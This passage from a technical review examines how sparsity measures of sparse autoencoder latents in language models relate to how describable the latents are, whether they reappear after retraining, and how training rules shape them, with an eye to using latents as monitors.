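The index is also an imperfect substitute for people. Klindt and colleagues used the same similarity judgments to imitate participants in the human study. They predicted people's choices moderately well for early layers of one network, scoring at best 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but did worse for later layers.

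The idea still seems right to me, because a description picks out inputs that have something in common. A fairer test would measure how tightly a unit's activity clusters on one set of images, then have people judge the unit using another set. Until someone runs this test, the result is better evidence about what we should measure than about whether sparsity predicts whether a feature can be described.

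### Dense latents that mean something

Latents that fire often are a test of whether features must be rare to be describable. Many researchers have treated these latents as nearly meaningless, and some have added penalties to the training loss to get rid of them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

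A first experiment tested whether dense latents are an accident of dictionary training. The researchers removed the directions spanned by the dense latents from the model's last-layer activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. Few dense latents appeared. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. So something in the model's activations gives rise to dense latents, but the experiment doesn't show whether a person could describe it.

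Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Latent activations can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be above or below its usual value. One fires when the quantity is high and the other when it is low. A monitor that reads only one covers half the range, but subtracting one activation from the other recovers the full range.

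The researchers sorted the latents they could make sense of into six kinds:

| Kind | What the latents follow | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with distance stronger than 0.4, positive or negative |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs between documents | Strengthening a latent often moved the model's writing towards the topic it followed in that document |
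| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | 40% of dense latents in the last layer; some affect how certain the model is |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | 21 latents, or 20% of dense latents in the last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word type predicts firing with a score of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance) for many dense latents in early layers |
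| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | One opposite pair covers most of it, with no obvious meaning |

The position and meaningful-word latents have good descriptions. Their density is expected rather than a defect, because every token has a position and a large share of words are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They would still be poor monitors for deception.

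The standard tests can underrate some other kinds of latents. A language model usually describes a latent based on the text that activates it, but that text may reveal little about an alphabet latent, which is associated with the first letter of the next token. Sun and colleagues found these latents by looking at the tokens each one makes more or less likely.

Context-binding latents are harder to label permanently, because a label that fits one document may not fit the next. In one text, a latent fired on facts about casinos while its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents fired on healthcare and a press conference. In an experiment that strengthened such latents while the model was writing, another language model judged which latent of the pair the result resembled. It answered "unclear" in 2–5% of cases when given examples from the same document, and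 in 53–80% when given examples from other documents.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of several sparse concepts. A high firing rate is therefore a good reason to inspect a latent closely before deciding whether to discard it.

Recordings from monkeys suggest another reason why dense units can be hard to describe. The macaque study *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used skewness to tell sparse neurons from non-sparse ones. For a feature that is either on or off, with firing rate $r$, skewness is

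$$\frac{1-2r}{\sqrt{r(1-r)}}.$$

Skewness is 9.8 for a feature that is on for 1% of inputs and −9.8 for one that is off for 1%, so unlike excess kurtosis, it distinguishes features that are rarely on from features that are rarely off.

But a skewness near zero could belong either to a neuron that responds to nothing in particular or to one of the study's cells with both preferred and anti-preferred features. To describe the second kind, we need examples from both ends of its range, which the human test with 18 images provides. An explanation based only on the excerpts that activate the neuron most would leave out its anti-preferred features.

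### Rare latents may never get a proper test

At the other extreme, it is hard to find enough firings to check a label. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens needs 10 million tokens, on average, to fire 100 times. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* used a sample of 12,288 tokens to exclude dead latents from one of its analyses. In a sample of that size, such a latent has an 88% chance of not firing at all, which would make it look dead.

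Bad labels for rare latents can also get perfect scores. Suppose the latent for Socrates and Los Angeles fires on one token in 10,000. If we test its label on 1,000 random tokens, there is a 90% chance that none of them activates it. The label "Socrates" then gets a perfect score by correctly predicting that the latent won't fire, and an unrelated label such as "volcanoes" would too. Latents that fire on nearly every token have a similar problem, because a label that predicts constant firing will be right on almost every token in the sample.

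The obvious solution is to search for inputs that activate the latent and include them. DAME does this by ranking examples from across each latent's range, but it excludes any latent that fires in fewer than 80 sequences. The typical sample in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* is 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens, so a latent has to fire in 5% of them. If firings are independent across tokens, the latent has to fire on about 0.3% of tokens. The average rate in the earlier example of a 16,000-latent dictionary was only 0.4%.

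In practice, DAME scores mostly common latents. It would need about eight million tokens to score a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens, and about 800,000 to score the Socrates latent. With fewer tokens, it gives these latents no score. This avoids misleading scores but leaves a gap for monitoring, since the behaviours people most want to catch are often rare.

Deliberate sampling can also make a label look more accurate than it is, just as a balanced test set can for a detector. The label may also fit thousands of ordinary passages that don't activate the latent, so it is worth testing it on a large random sample as well, mainly to look for such passages.

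### Does a lower L0 give better labels?

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found little evidence that sparsity predicts whether a feature can be described, although dictionary designers often hope it does. The paper examined 88 groups of dictionaries. The dictionaries in each group had the same design and width but different values of L0. In 53 groups, dictionaries with lower L0 tended to have better DAME scores, and in the other 35 they tended to have worse ones. Only 3.4% of the correlations were statistically significant, and we would expect about 5% if L0 and DAME scores were unrelated.

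Many of these groups contained only three or six dictionaries, too few to reliably detect a modest effect. The 53-to-35 split is consistent with a small benefit from lower L0, but it doesn't support judging a dictionary's labels by its L0.

A ranking that combined L0, reconstruction error and the share of latents that almost never fire did a little better. Its rank correlation with average DAME scores was 0.36, or 0.71 for the most dominant quarter of latents. Even for those latents, only one or two of the ten highest-ranked configurations were among the ten with the best descriptions. The ranking is therefore a poor way to choose between good dictionaries, though it might help rule out bad ones.

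### Dominant latents have slightly worse labels

L0 treats all active latents equally, though a few of them may account for much of the activity. Dominance measures this directly. If $z_i(x)$ is latent $i$'s activation on input $x$, its dominance there is

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{z_i(x)}{\sum_j z_j(x)}.$$

Averaging over inputs gives the latent's mean dominance, which we can split into two parts:

$$\bar\rho_i = r_i \times s_i,$$

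where $r_i$ is the firing rate and $s_i$ is the average share of activation on inputs where the latent fires. So a latent that fires on 1% of inputs and has a 30% share each time has the same mean dominance as one that fires on every input with a 0.3% share. These would be very different latents to monitor.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measured dominance in more than 600 dictionaries. The ten most frequently firing latents held 7.8% of the activation on an input in the median dictionary, and over 30% in some. If 16,000 latents shared the activation equally, any ten would hold 0.06%.

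Dominance tended to rise as L0 fell. Among dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, it did so in 17 of 18 combinations of width and design. Each combination had only three dictionaries, so the individual correlations are weak evidence, but such a consistent direction is unlikely to be due to chance. In other models, the relationship was also strong for some dictionary designs, but weak or mixed for others.

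The paper suggests that sparsity constraints may concentrate activity in a few latents instead of splitting it into finer pieces. But some of the rise could occur simply because fewer latents are active. If ten latents of average strength fire on every input, they hold 10% of the activation when L0 is 100 and 20% when L0 is 50, even if they haven't changed. We would need to see their activations grow, or their labels get worse, to conclude that they had come to represent what other latents used to represent.

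On DAME, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8%, and the rest 64.1%. The gap is small and about a third of dictionaries didn't have it, but it held up in several checks. Longer explanations didn't remove it. The researchers also tried two language models as writers and judges of explanations, in all four combinations. The average gap across six dictionaries had the same sign each time, but ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points. I trust the direction of this result much more than its size.

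Dominant latents also had worse labels than other latents that fire about equally often. The gap was 2.1 points in this comparison and 1.6 points without matching on firing rate. A high firing rate therefore doesn't explain the gap. The more likely cause is the other part of dominance, a large share of the activation when the latent fires.

Klindt and colleagues' study of neurons in a vision network provides contrary evidence. Neurons that were active along with the rest of the layer had lower interpretability scores. A neuron that fires when others are quiet has a large share of the activation, so this result suggests that a larger share goes with higher interpretability. The two studies differ in their models, units and scoring methods, and I don't know which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

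The newly trained GPT-2 dictionaries are another exception. Their most dominant quarter of latents scored 65.3%, higher than the other quarters, which scored between 62.5% and 62.7%. GPT-2 is also where lower L0 consistently went with higher dominance, so it is hard to argue that lowering L0 worsens labels by creating dominant latents that are harder to describe.

The scoring method also matters. Two dictionaries had large gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points on DAME, but the gaps disappeared when the researchers rescored the same latents only on whether they fired. The labels of dominant latents may therefore predict *whether* they fire much better than how strongly. The evidence is weak because it comes from only two dictionaries, both chosen for their large gaps, but a monitor with a high threshold would depend on the predictions of strength that seem to fail.

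### What dominant latents seem to mix

Synthetic data offer a clue about why the labels are worse. The researchers behind DAME trained 105 dictionaries on activations built from 128 known concepts, so they didn't need a language model to judge the latents. For each latent, they found the concept that best matched its activity, and also the best match of the form "either of these two concepts". The table gives the average correlations on held-out data:

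| Latents | Best single concept | Either of two concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Most dominant quarter | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Other three quarters | 0.27 | 0.36 |

Dominant latents followed their best single concept more closely than other latents did, but they also followed a second one, like the latent for Socrates or Los Angeles. A label that names one concept misses part of what they do, even though they may detect that concept better than other latents.

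This comparison puts narrow latents at a disadvantage, because a latent that fires only on some examples of a concept has a low correlation with the whole concept even if it never fires on anything else. A separate test therefore measured how reliably a concept was present when a latent fired, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (always). Dominant latents scored slightly lower than the rest in dictionaries of every width, averaging 0.08–0.09 against 0.10–0.11. Both groups scored far below 1, so this benchmark is better evidence of the direction of the difference than of what good latents look like.

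In real dictionaries, dominant latents are also more likely to have near-duplicates. Two latents are near-duplicates if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, latents in the most dominant quarter had on average 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as active latents overall.

Near-duplicate latents don't always fire together. In a dictionary for the small language model Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another mostly on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample of text, but only seven times on the same token. Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations usually made "aim" a more likely next word. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calls this feature sharding, where several latents write nearly the same thing into the model in different contexts.

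Splitting a concept across several latents, or sharding, can make a dictionary look better on some sparsity measures. Suppose a concept appears on 4% of inputs and one latent detects it perfectly. If four latents divide those inputs equally, each fires on 1%. L0 stays the same, but each latent has a Hoyer score of 0.90, up from 0.80 for the single latent. Each may also get an accurate label, such as "colour words in descriptions of clothing". But each latent has only 25% recall for the full concept.

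When one concept is split across several latents, the problem is fairly easy to fix, unlike when a latent is missing from the dictionary. Before using a latent as a monitor, we can search for others with similar decoder directions, read the inputs that activate them, and add together the ones that belong to the same concept. The combined feature will be less sparse than any of its parts, and its label will probably be simpler.

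## Does sparsity predict whether a feature reappears when the dictionary is retrained?

Firing rate only weakly predicts whether a feature reappears, and in most studies rare features reappear less often than common ones. How strongly a feature fires and how close its direction is to other features' directions in the same dictionary are better predictors. Nobody appears to have tested the Hoyer, Treves–Rolls or kurtosis measures as predictors.

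*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) points out that if features don't reappear, researchers have to identify and label a new set after each retraining. The paper also tests whether labels carry over. It pairs the latents of two dictionaries for Pythia-160M, then has a language model explain each latent and rate the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10. Ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs with similar directions (a cosine similarity above 0.58) and 1.7 for pairs with almost unrelated ones (below 0.11). So if a feature's direction reappears, its label usually still fits.

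### Matching features across runs

The latents of a dictionary have no natural order, so latent 500 in one run usually has nothing to do with latent 500 in another. Most studies therefore compare decoder directions and count two latents as the same feature if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but it is far above the similarity of two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions, which is typically only about 0.04.

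One way to pair latents is to match each with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several get the same one. Another is the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the choice makes little difference. They also use a stricter test, which counts a latent as "shared" only if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict share alongside the average best similarity and the share of latents above 0.7. Percentages from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same test.

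We can also compare when latents fire. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this comparison can completely disagree with the comparison of directions, even when both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. For example, two latents can have the same direction but never fire together, because they divide a concept's inputs between them. Conversely, if two concepts always occur together, a latent for one fires on exactly the same inputs as a latent for the other, though their directions may be perpendicular. Shared firing matters more for monitoring, because a monitor's alerts depend on when the latent fires.

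The two methods often lead to similar conclusions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared dictionary designs on a vision model and found the same consistency ranking whether it matched latents by direction or by their activations on 50,000 images.

### How much of a dictionary comes back?

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. In dictionaries with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents passed the strict test, compared with 42% in dictionaries with about 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M. When they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Overlap was lower in wider dictionaries and rose with longer training.

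Some of the latents that didn't reappear had very good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other dictionary fired on fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. If we had built a monitor on the first latent, we would have lost that latent when we retrained the dictionary.

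Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting an average similarity of about 0.80 between paired latents in their Pythia-160M dictionaries. But these dictionaries were half as wide, and they chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results. Many latents could also fail a strict test even when the average is 0.80.

Two or three training runs are too few to distinguish a feature that reappears half the time from one that nearly always does. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Longer training reduced the second group, but it was still about 8% of features with ten billion training tokens.

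Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Language models could still write high-scoring explanations for the latents, but few of the latents reappeared after retraining. Retraining can therefore reveal a failure that explanation scores don't detect.

### Are common features more likely to reappear?

There is good reason to expect common features to reappear more often than rare ones. A dictionary has room for a limited number of concepts, and representing a common one usually reduces the total reconstruction error more. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, dictionaries of increasing size recover the most prevalent concepts first. As the theory predicts, in the paper's dictionaries for models that turn whole texts into vectors, about 70% of the features found with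 roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000 latents.

Song and colleagues found that similarity between runs rose with firing rate:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
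| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

Differences between the five groups account for only about 6% of the total variation in similarity, and the rest is among latents that fire about equally often. The first and last rows differ greatly, but together they contain only 1% of the latents.

Giving a dictionary more latents than there are concepts can also make its latents less consistent between runs. In a synthetic test by Song and colleagues, the dictionaries had 160 latents for 80 concepts. The latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true concepts, but 0.77 to the latents from another run. Several latents can each match the same concept well, and different runs learn different sets of them.

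This might explain a puzzling pattern in Paulo and Belrose's results. As expected, the latents that fired most often had matches in every run and the rarest had none. But many latents without a match fired more often than latents that appeared in all nine dictionaries.

### Predicting recurrence from a single run

Training several dictionaries to find out which features reappear takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this from a single dictionary. They trained dictionaries with 8,192 latents on activations from halfway through Pythia-70m, using the TopK rule, which fixes the L0 at about $k$. They used three values of $k$ and three random initializations for each, training every dictionary on the same billion tokens in the same order.

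A feature counted as stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both other dictionaries, and as unstable if it had no such match in either. The prediction test excluded features with a match in only one of them, and features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens.

| $k$ | Latents firing at least 100 times | Stable share of all latents | AUROC, firing rate alone | AUROC, six statistics |
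|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% | 0.606 | 0.868 |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% | 0.678 | 0.863 |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% | 0.599 | 0.708 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature has a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table uses one of the three dictionaries at each $k$ as the reference. At $k = 64$, firing rate had an average AUROC of 0.610 when each of the three dictionaries was used as the reference in turn.

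Dead latents, which made up 69.3% of the dictionary, only partly explain the drop in stability at $k = 256$. Only about 16% of the latents that fired were stable. Adjusting the similarity threshold for each $k$ didn't fully explain the drop either. Stability may be low because 256 active latents are a lot for a space of 512 dimensions, so many different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well.

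In this experiment, features therefore recurred more often at lower L0, but the recurring features may not be better detectors. *Sparse but Wrong* shows that when L0 is too low, training favors features that mix correlated concepts. This applies to every run, so the same mixed features could keep reappearing.

Lim and colleagues compared six statistics that anyone can compute from one dictionary. These are the averages at $k = 64$:

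| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC alone | Drop in AUROC when removed from the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | Average cosine similarity to the ten nearest latents in the same dictionary | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Rise in reconstruction error from deleting the feature where it fires | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | Average strength when the feature fires | 0.780 | 0.037 |
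| Encoder norm | Length of the encoder direction | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Firing rate | Share of tokens on which the feature fires | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | Constant added to the feature's score before the TopK rule | 0.545 | 0.004 |

All six together had an AUROC of 0.869. Removing firing rate made no difference, so whatever it contributes is already in the other five.

The result for crowding surprised the researchers, who had expected every run to find an isolated direction, but thought different runs could find different directions in a crowded region. A feature in a crowded region might also be more likely to have a match within the threshold by chance. To check this, they randomly rotated the other dictionary, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence. No pair then reached 0.7, and crowding predicted which features had the closest matches no better than chance.

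The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded tenth of features. These results are strong evidence that the matches are real.

One explanation the paper offers is that crowded regions contain important concepts that many latents represent in every run. If so, a feature there may cover only part of a broad concept, and we should check its recall before relying on it, even if it reappears reliably.

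Suvorikova and colleagues also found that strength mattered. They weighted each latent by its energy, the average of its squared activation, and compared dictionaries of two widths for each of three language models. The lowest-energy latents, which held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch between runs, while the highest-energy latents, which held half the energy, accounted for 16–29%.

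The very strongest features can be an exception. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined five models whose activations vary mostly along a single direction. The 50 features most important to each model had matches in other runs only 5–11% of the time, compared with 47–63% for the whole dictionary. In the middle layers of such models, 70–99.9% of the variance can lie along that direction, and each run divides it among a different set of features. This matters less for monitoring because the latents Sun and colleagues found along the direction of greatest variation had no obvious meaning.

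### A rule that failed on GPT-2

Lim and colleagues then applied the rule they had fitted on Pythia-70m to other models. The rule converts each of six statistics to a number of standard deviations from its average, then adds the results with fixed weights. With the averages and standard deviations from Pythia-70m, it worked almost as well on larger Pythia models as rules fitted to those models directly. On GPT-2 small, its AUROC was 0.414, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to rank unstable features above stable ones.

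The problem was reconstruction contribution, which varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70m. A difference of one standard deviation between two GPT-2 features therefore counted as 142 Pythia-70m standard deviations, which outweighed the other five statistics. The first token of each text was probably part of the cause, because its activation vector was 34 times as long as the median in GPT-2 but only nine times as long in Pythia-70m.

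Recomputing the averages and standard deviations on GPT-2 raised the AUROC to 0.772, close to the 0.823 of a rule fitted to GPT-2. This correction does not require knowing which GPT-2 features are stable. The weights were still useful once the scale was corrected. An absolute cut-off chosen on one family of models can fail on another for the same reason, so percentiles within each dictionary are safer.

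Hoyer, Treves–Rolls, Gini and kurtosis would avoid this failure because they don't depend on scale. But their typical values still depend on firing rates, which differ between dictionaries, so a fixed cut-off such as a Hoyer score of 0.2 can select a very different share of the features in each dictionary.

In Lim and colleagues' study, firing rate alone predicted whether a GPT-2 feature would reappear no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.494. But in the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on only 0.18%. Both results may be right, because a few very common features can raise the stable group's average without changing which feature fires more often in most pairs of stable and unstable features. The studies also used different layers and training text, and Lim and colleagues excluded the rarest features.

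### When a feature is lost but its subspace survives

If a feature doesn't reappear, the information it carried may still be in the new dictionary. Suppose several concepts lie in the same plane of a model's activation space. One run might cover the plane with latents pointing north and east, and another with latents pointing north-east and south-east. Neither latent from the first run has a very close match in the second, but both pairs cover the same plane.

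Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic version of this, with 80 concepts whose directions were unrelated and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. Features for the 80 unrelated concepts reappeared in nearly every run, while features for the other 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time.

They found signs of the same thing in GPT-2, where the unstable features of one run lay mostly in the same subspace (a set of directions, like the plane but with more dimensions) as those of another. A monitor could therefore read a group of latents, or use a probe trained on the subspace, if no single latent reappears after retraining. But the unstable features effectively spanned about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so knowing that a lost feature lies in that subspace doesn't narrow the search much.

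The unstable features were also less useful on average. Deleting unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many to compensate for their lower firing rate. Explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, whose explanations more often mentioned phrases. Using only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

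### Real detectors that don't reappear

A feature shouldn't be discarded just because it is unstable, as a study of a protein model shows. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) examined dictionaries for Boltz-1, which predicts the shapes of proteins. For each latent, a language model saw four stretches of protein on which the latent fired and one from elsewhere, and had to pick the odd one out. Of the 17 latents with an average similarity of at least 0.5 to their matches in two other runs, nine passed this test. Only eight of the other 124 passed, but those eight were nearly half of all the latents that did.

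An earlier comparison matched the most and least stable latents on firing rate and found no difference in interpretability. Jedryszek and Crook attribute this to the matched sample, which was mostly high-frequency latents. Almost none of these were clearly interpretable, so there was little room for a difference to appear. If this explanation is right, the result need not mean that firing rate explains the whole link between stability and interpretability.

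The researchers then used biological labels to score latents across 21 layers. Among latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing rate, selecting the stable ones nearly doubled the share that matched a known concept. Among the fifth that fired most often, it made no difference. The usefulness of stability therefore depends on firing rate, but firing rate doesn't fully explain it. The main caveat is that the researchers chose the lower range for the odd-one-out test after their first comparison failed.

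"Low-frequency" is also relative here. These dictionaries have 2,048 latents and a $k$ of 256, so the average latent is nonzero on 12.5% of inputs, which would count as dense in a language model.

Four latents that fired where proteins bind zinc fell below the stability cut-off, as did one that fired on a short sequence found in certain enzymes. The enzyme latent fired on nine of the sequence's 23 occurrences and nowhere else in the proteins that contained it. A stability filter would have discarded all five latents. The subspace around them did not reappear either, although five latents are too few to generalise from.

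The features that best detected a type of amino acid, a simple and common concept, passed a strict matching test 56% of the time, compared with only 15% for those that best detected biological functions. A latent for an unusual form of deception may be more like the second group. If such a latent performs well on labelled examples, it makes sense to keep it while the current dictionary is in use and plan to look for a replacement after retraining.

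### Changing the data as well

Most of these experiments use the same training data, often in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that a shared order probably makes features easier to match. In practice, a new dictionary may be trained on different data, and the language model may have changed, so recurrence could be lower than in these experiments.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK, a variant that applies the TopK limit across a batch of tokens, the share of latents that passed the strict test rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9%. But reconstruction was close to its final quality early on, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary's features have stabilized.

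Even these figures may overstate how often features reappear. In two of the paper's three example pairs of matched latents, both latents have the same index number. That would be extremely unlikely in dictionaries with 65,000 latents unless both dictionaries started from the same random weights, which would make matching easier.

The examples also show why a match needs a similarity threshold. One latent fired on words about cancer, disease and research, while its partner fired on mathematical expressions, code and lists. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired these latents, but their average similarity was only 0.4–0.6.

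Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on five different data distributions and found that 26–59% of features had matches across pairs of dictionaries. Their theory predicts that the shared features represent concepts that occur often in both sets of data. A team that wants a feature to survive retraining could therefore make sure that its concept still occurs often in the new data.

### Would Hoyer or kurtosis do better?

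None of these studies tests whether Hoyer, Treves–Rolls or kurtosis predicts recurrence. The closest result is in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which found a correlation of only 0.15 between kurtosis and description scores.

We can still work out what these measures could add to firing rate. Let $r$ be a feature's firing rate, and let $c$ be the standard deviation of its nonzero activations divided by their mean. The quantity $a$ behind both Hoyer and Treves–Rolls is then

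$$a = \frac{r}{1 + c^2}.$$

If $c$ were the same for every feature, both measures would rank features by firing rate alone, with the rarest features counted as the sparsest. Suppose also that the 0.610 for Pythia-70m reflects common features reappearing more often, as in the data from Song and colleagues. Then, in a pair with one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one would have the higher Hoyer score only 39% of the time.

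Hoyer can therefore add predictive information beyond firing rate only if $c$ helps predict recurrence. Kurtosis has a similar limitation, because for a rarely firing feature it is roughly $1/r$ times a number that depends on the shape of the nonzero activations. Neither measure uses the average strength of those activations, which was one of the best predictors in Pythia-70m.

The relative spread of activations could still help predict whether a feature reappears after retraining. Testing this would take little new work, because researchers who have already labelled features as stable or unstable could compute both scores from the activations they used to measure firing rate.

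## How does the way a dictionary is trained change its sparsity scores?

Different training rules for dictionaries control different sparsity scores. If a rule fixes a score, comparing dictionaries on that score only shows the setting the researcher chose. Two TopK dictionaries with $k = 32$ both have an L0 of 32, even if one contains excellent detectors and the other contains useless ones. They can still differ on scores that the rule doesn't fix.

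| Design | What training controls | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Pushes down summed activation | L0, firing rates |
| JumpReLU | Pushes down L0, with a learned threshold for each latent | Exact L0, firing rates |
| TopK | Fixes the L0 of every input | Firing rates |
| BatchTopK | Fixes the average L0 of each training batch | L0 of each input, firing rates |
| Matryoshka | No sparsity score of its own | Whatever the rule it is combined with leaves free |
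| Winner-take-all | Fixes each latent's firing rate in a training batch | L0 of each input, firing rates after training |
| Feature Choice | Fixes each latent's firing rate in a batch, at different levels for different latents | L0 of each input |

### Penalties and learned thresholds

L0 depends nonlinearly on the weight $\lambda$ of an L1 penalty, and the relationship differs between models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore built a controller that adjusts $\lambda$ during training until L0 reaches a target, so that they could compare designs at the same L0 in their synthetic benchmark.

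The L1 penalty also makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose only one latent is active on an input, and its activation would be $s$ in the best reconstruction. With the penalty, training favours the activation $z$ that minimises $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is $s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, report that activations lost up to about 25% of their size in a dictionary for Pythia-70M with an L0 of about 22.

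Shrinkage can raise a latent's Hoyer score without changing when it fires. For example, if a latent fires on 10% of inputs, with strength 1 on half of them and strength 3 on the other half, a $\lambda$ of 1 reduces these strengths to 0.5 and 2.5. The firing rate is still 10%, but the Hoyer score rises from 0.72 to 0.74 because the nonzero activations now vary more relative to their mean.

JumpReLU avoids this by giving each latent a learned threshold. Activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it keep their full value. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives JumpReLU and TopK from an L0 penalty, and derives ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, from an L1 penalty.

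JumpReLU can still miss its intended L0. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise to the latents and used a loss that penalised any distance from a target L0 of 256. L0 fell to 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings and rose 30% above the target at a lower noise level. JumpReLU's thresholds aren't a good guide to its sparsity. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's dictionaries, BatchTopK's threshold fell as L0 rose, which is expected, but JumpReLU's thresholds rose, perhaps to offset a rise in the encoder's bias.

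### Fixing the number of active latents

Makhzani and Frey introduced the TopK rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). The rule allows the same number of latents, $k$, on every input. Some inputs are much simpler than others, so a $k$ that suits the average input is too high for some and too low for others. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the example of the marker that opens each text. Its activation vector is always the same, so it should be easy to reconstruct, yet TopK allows it as many latents as any other input.

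BatchTopK lets harder inputs use more latents. For a batch of $N$ inputs, it keeps the $N \times k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero (*BehaviorBox*, 2025). This would make a latent's activation depend on the other inputs in the batch, which is awkward for a monitor. After training, researchers can instead use a constant threshold that gives an average L0 of $k$, as *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) does. But the threshold guarantees that average only on inputs like those used to choose it.

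The L0 of a BatchTopK dictionary in use can be far from $k$. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trained TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries on the outputs of three image models. For CLIP with $k = 10$, about 1% of latents were active on a test image in the narrowest TopK dictionary, compared with 4% in its BatchTopK counterpart. For BLIP2, the narrowest BatchTopK dictionaries had about 3% of latents active whether $k$ was 10, 32 or 64. Comparing such dictionaries by $k$ would therefore misrepresent how sparse they are in use.

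A Matryoshka dictionary is trained to reconstruct the input from nested sets of latents, first using one group alone, then the first two groups together, and so on until it uses all the latents. The loss adds up the errors from these reconstructions. This changes the reconstruction term but not the sparsity rule, so a Matryoshka dictionary that uses BatchTopK has the same average L0 in training as an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary with the same $k$.

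### Fixing how often each latent fires

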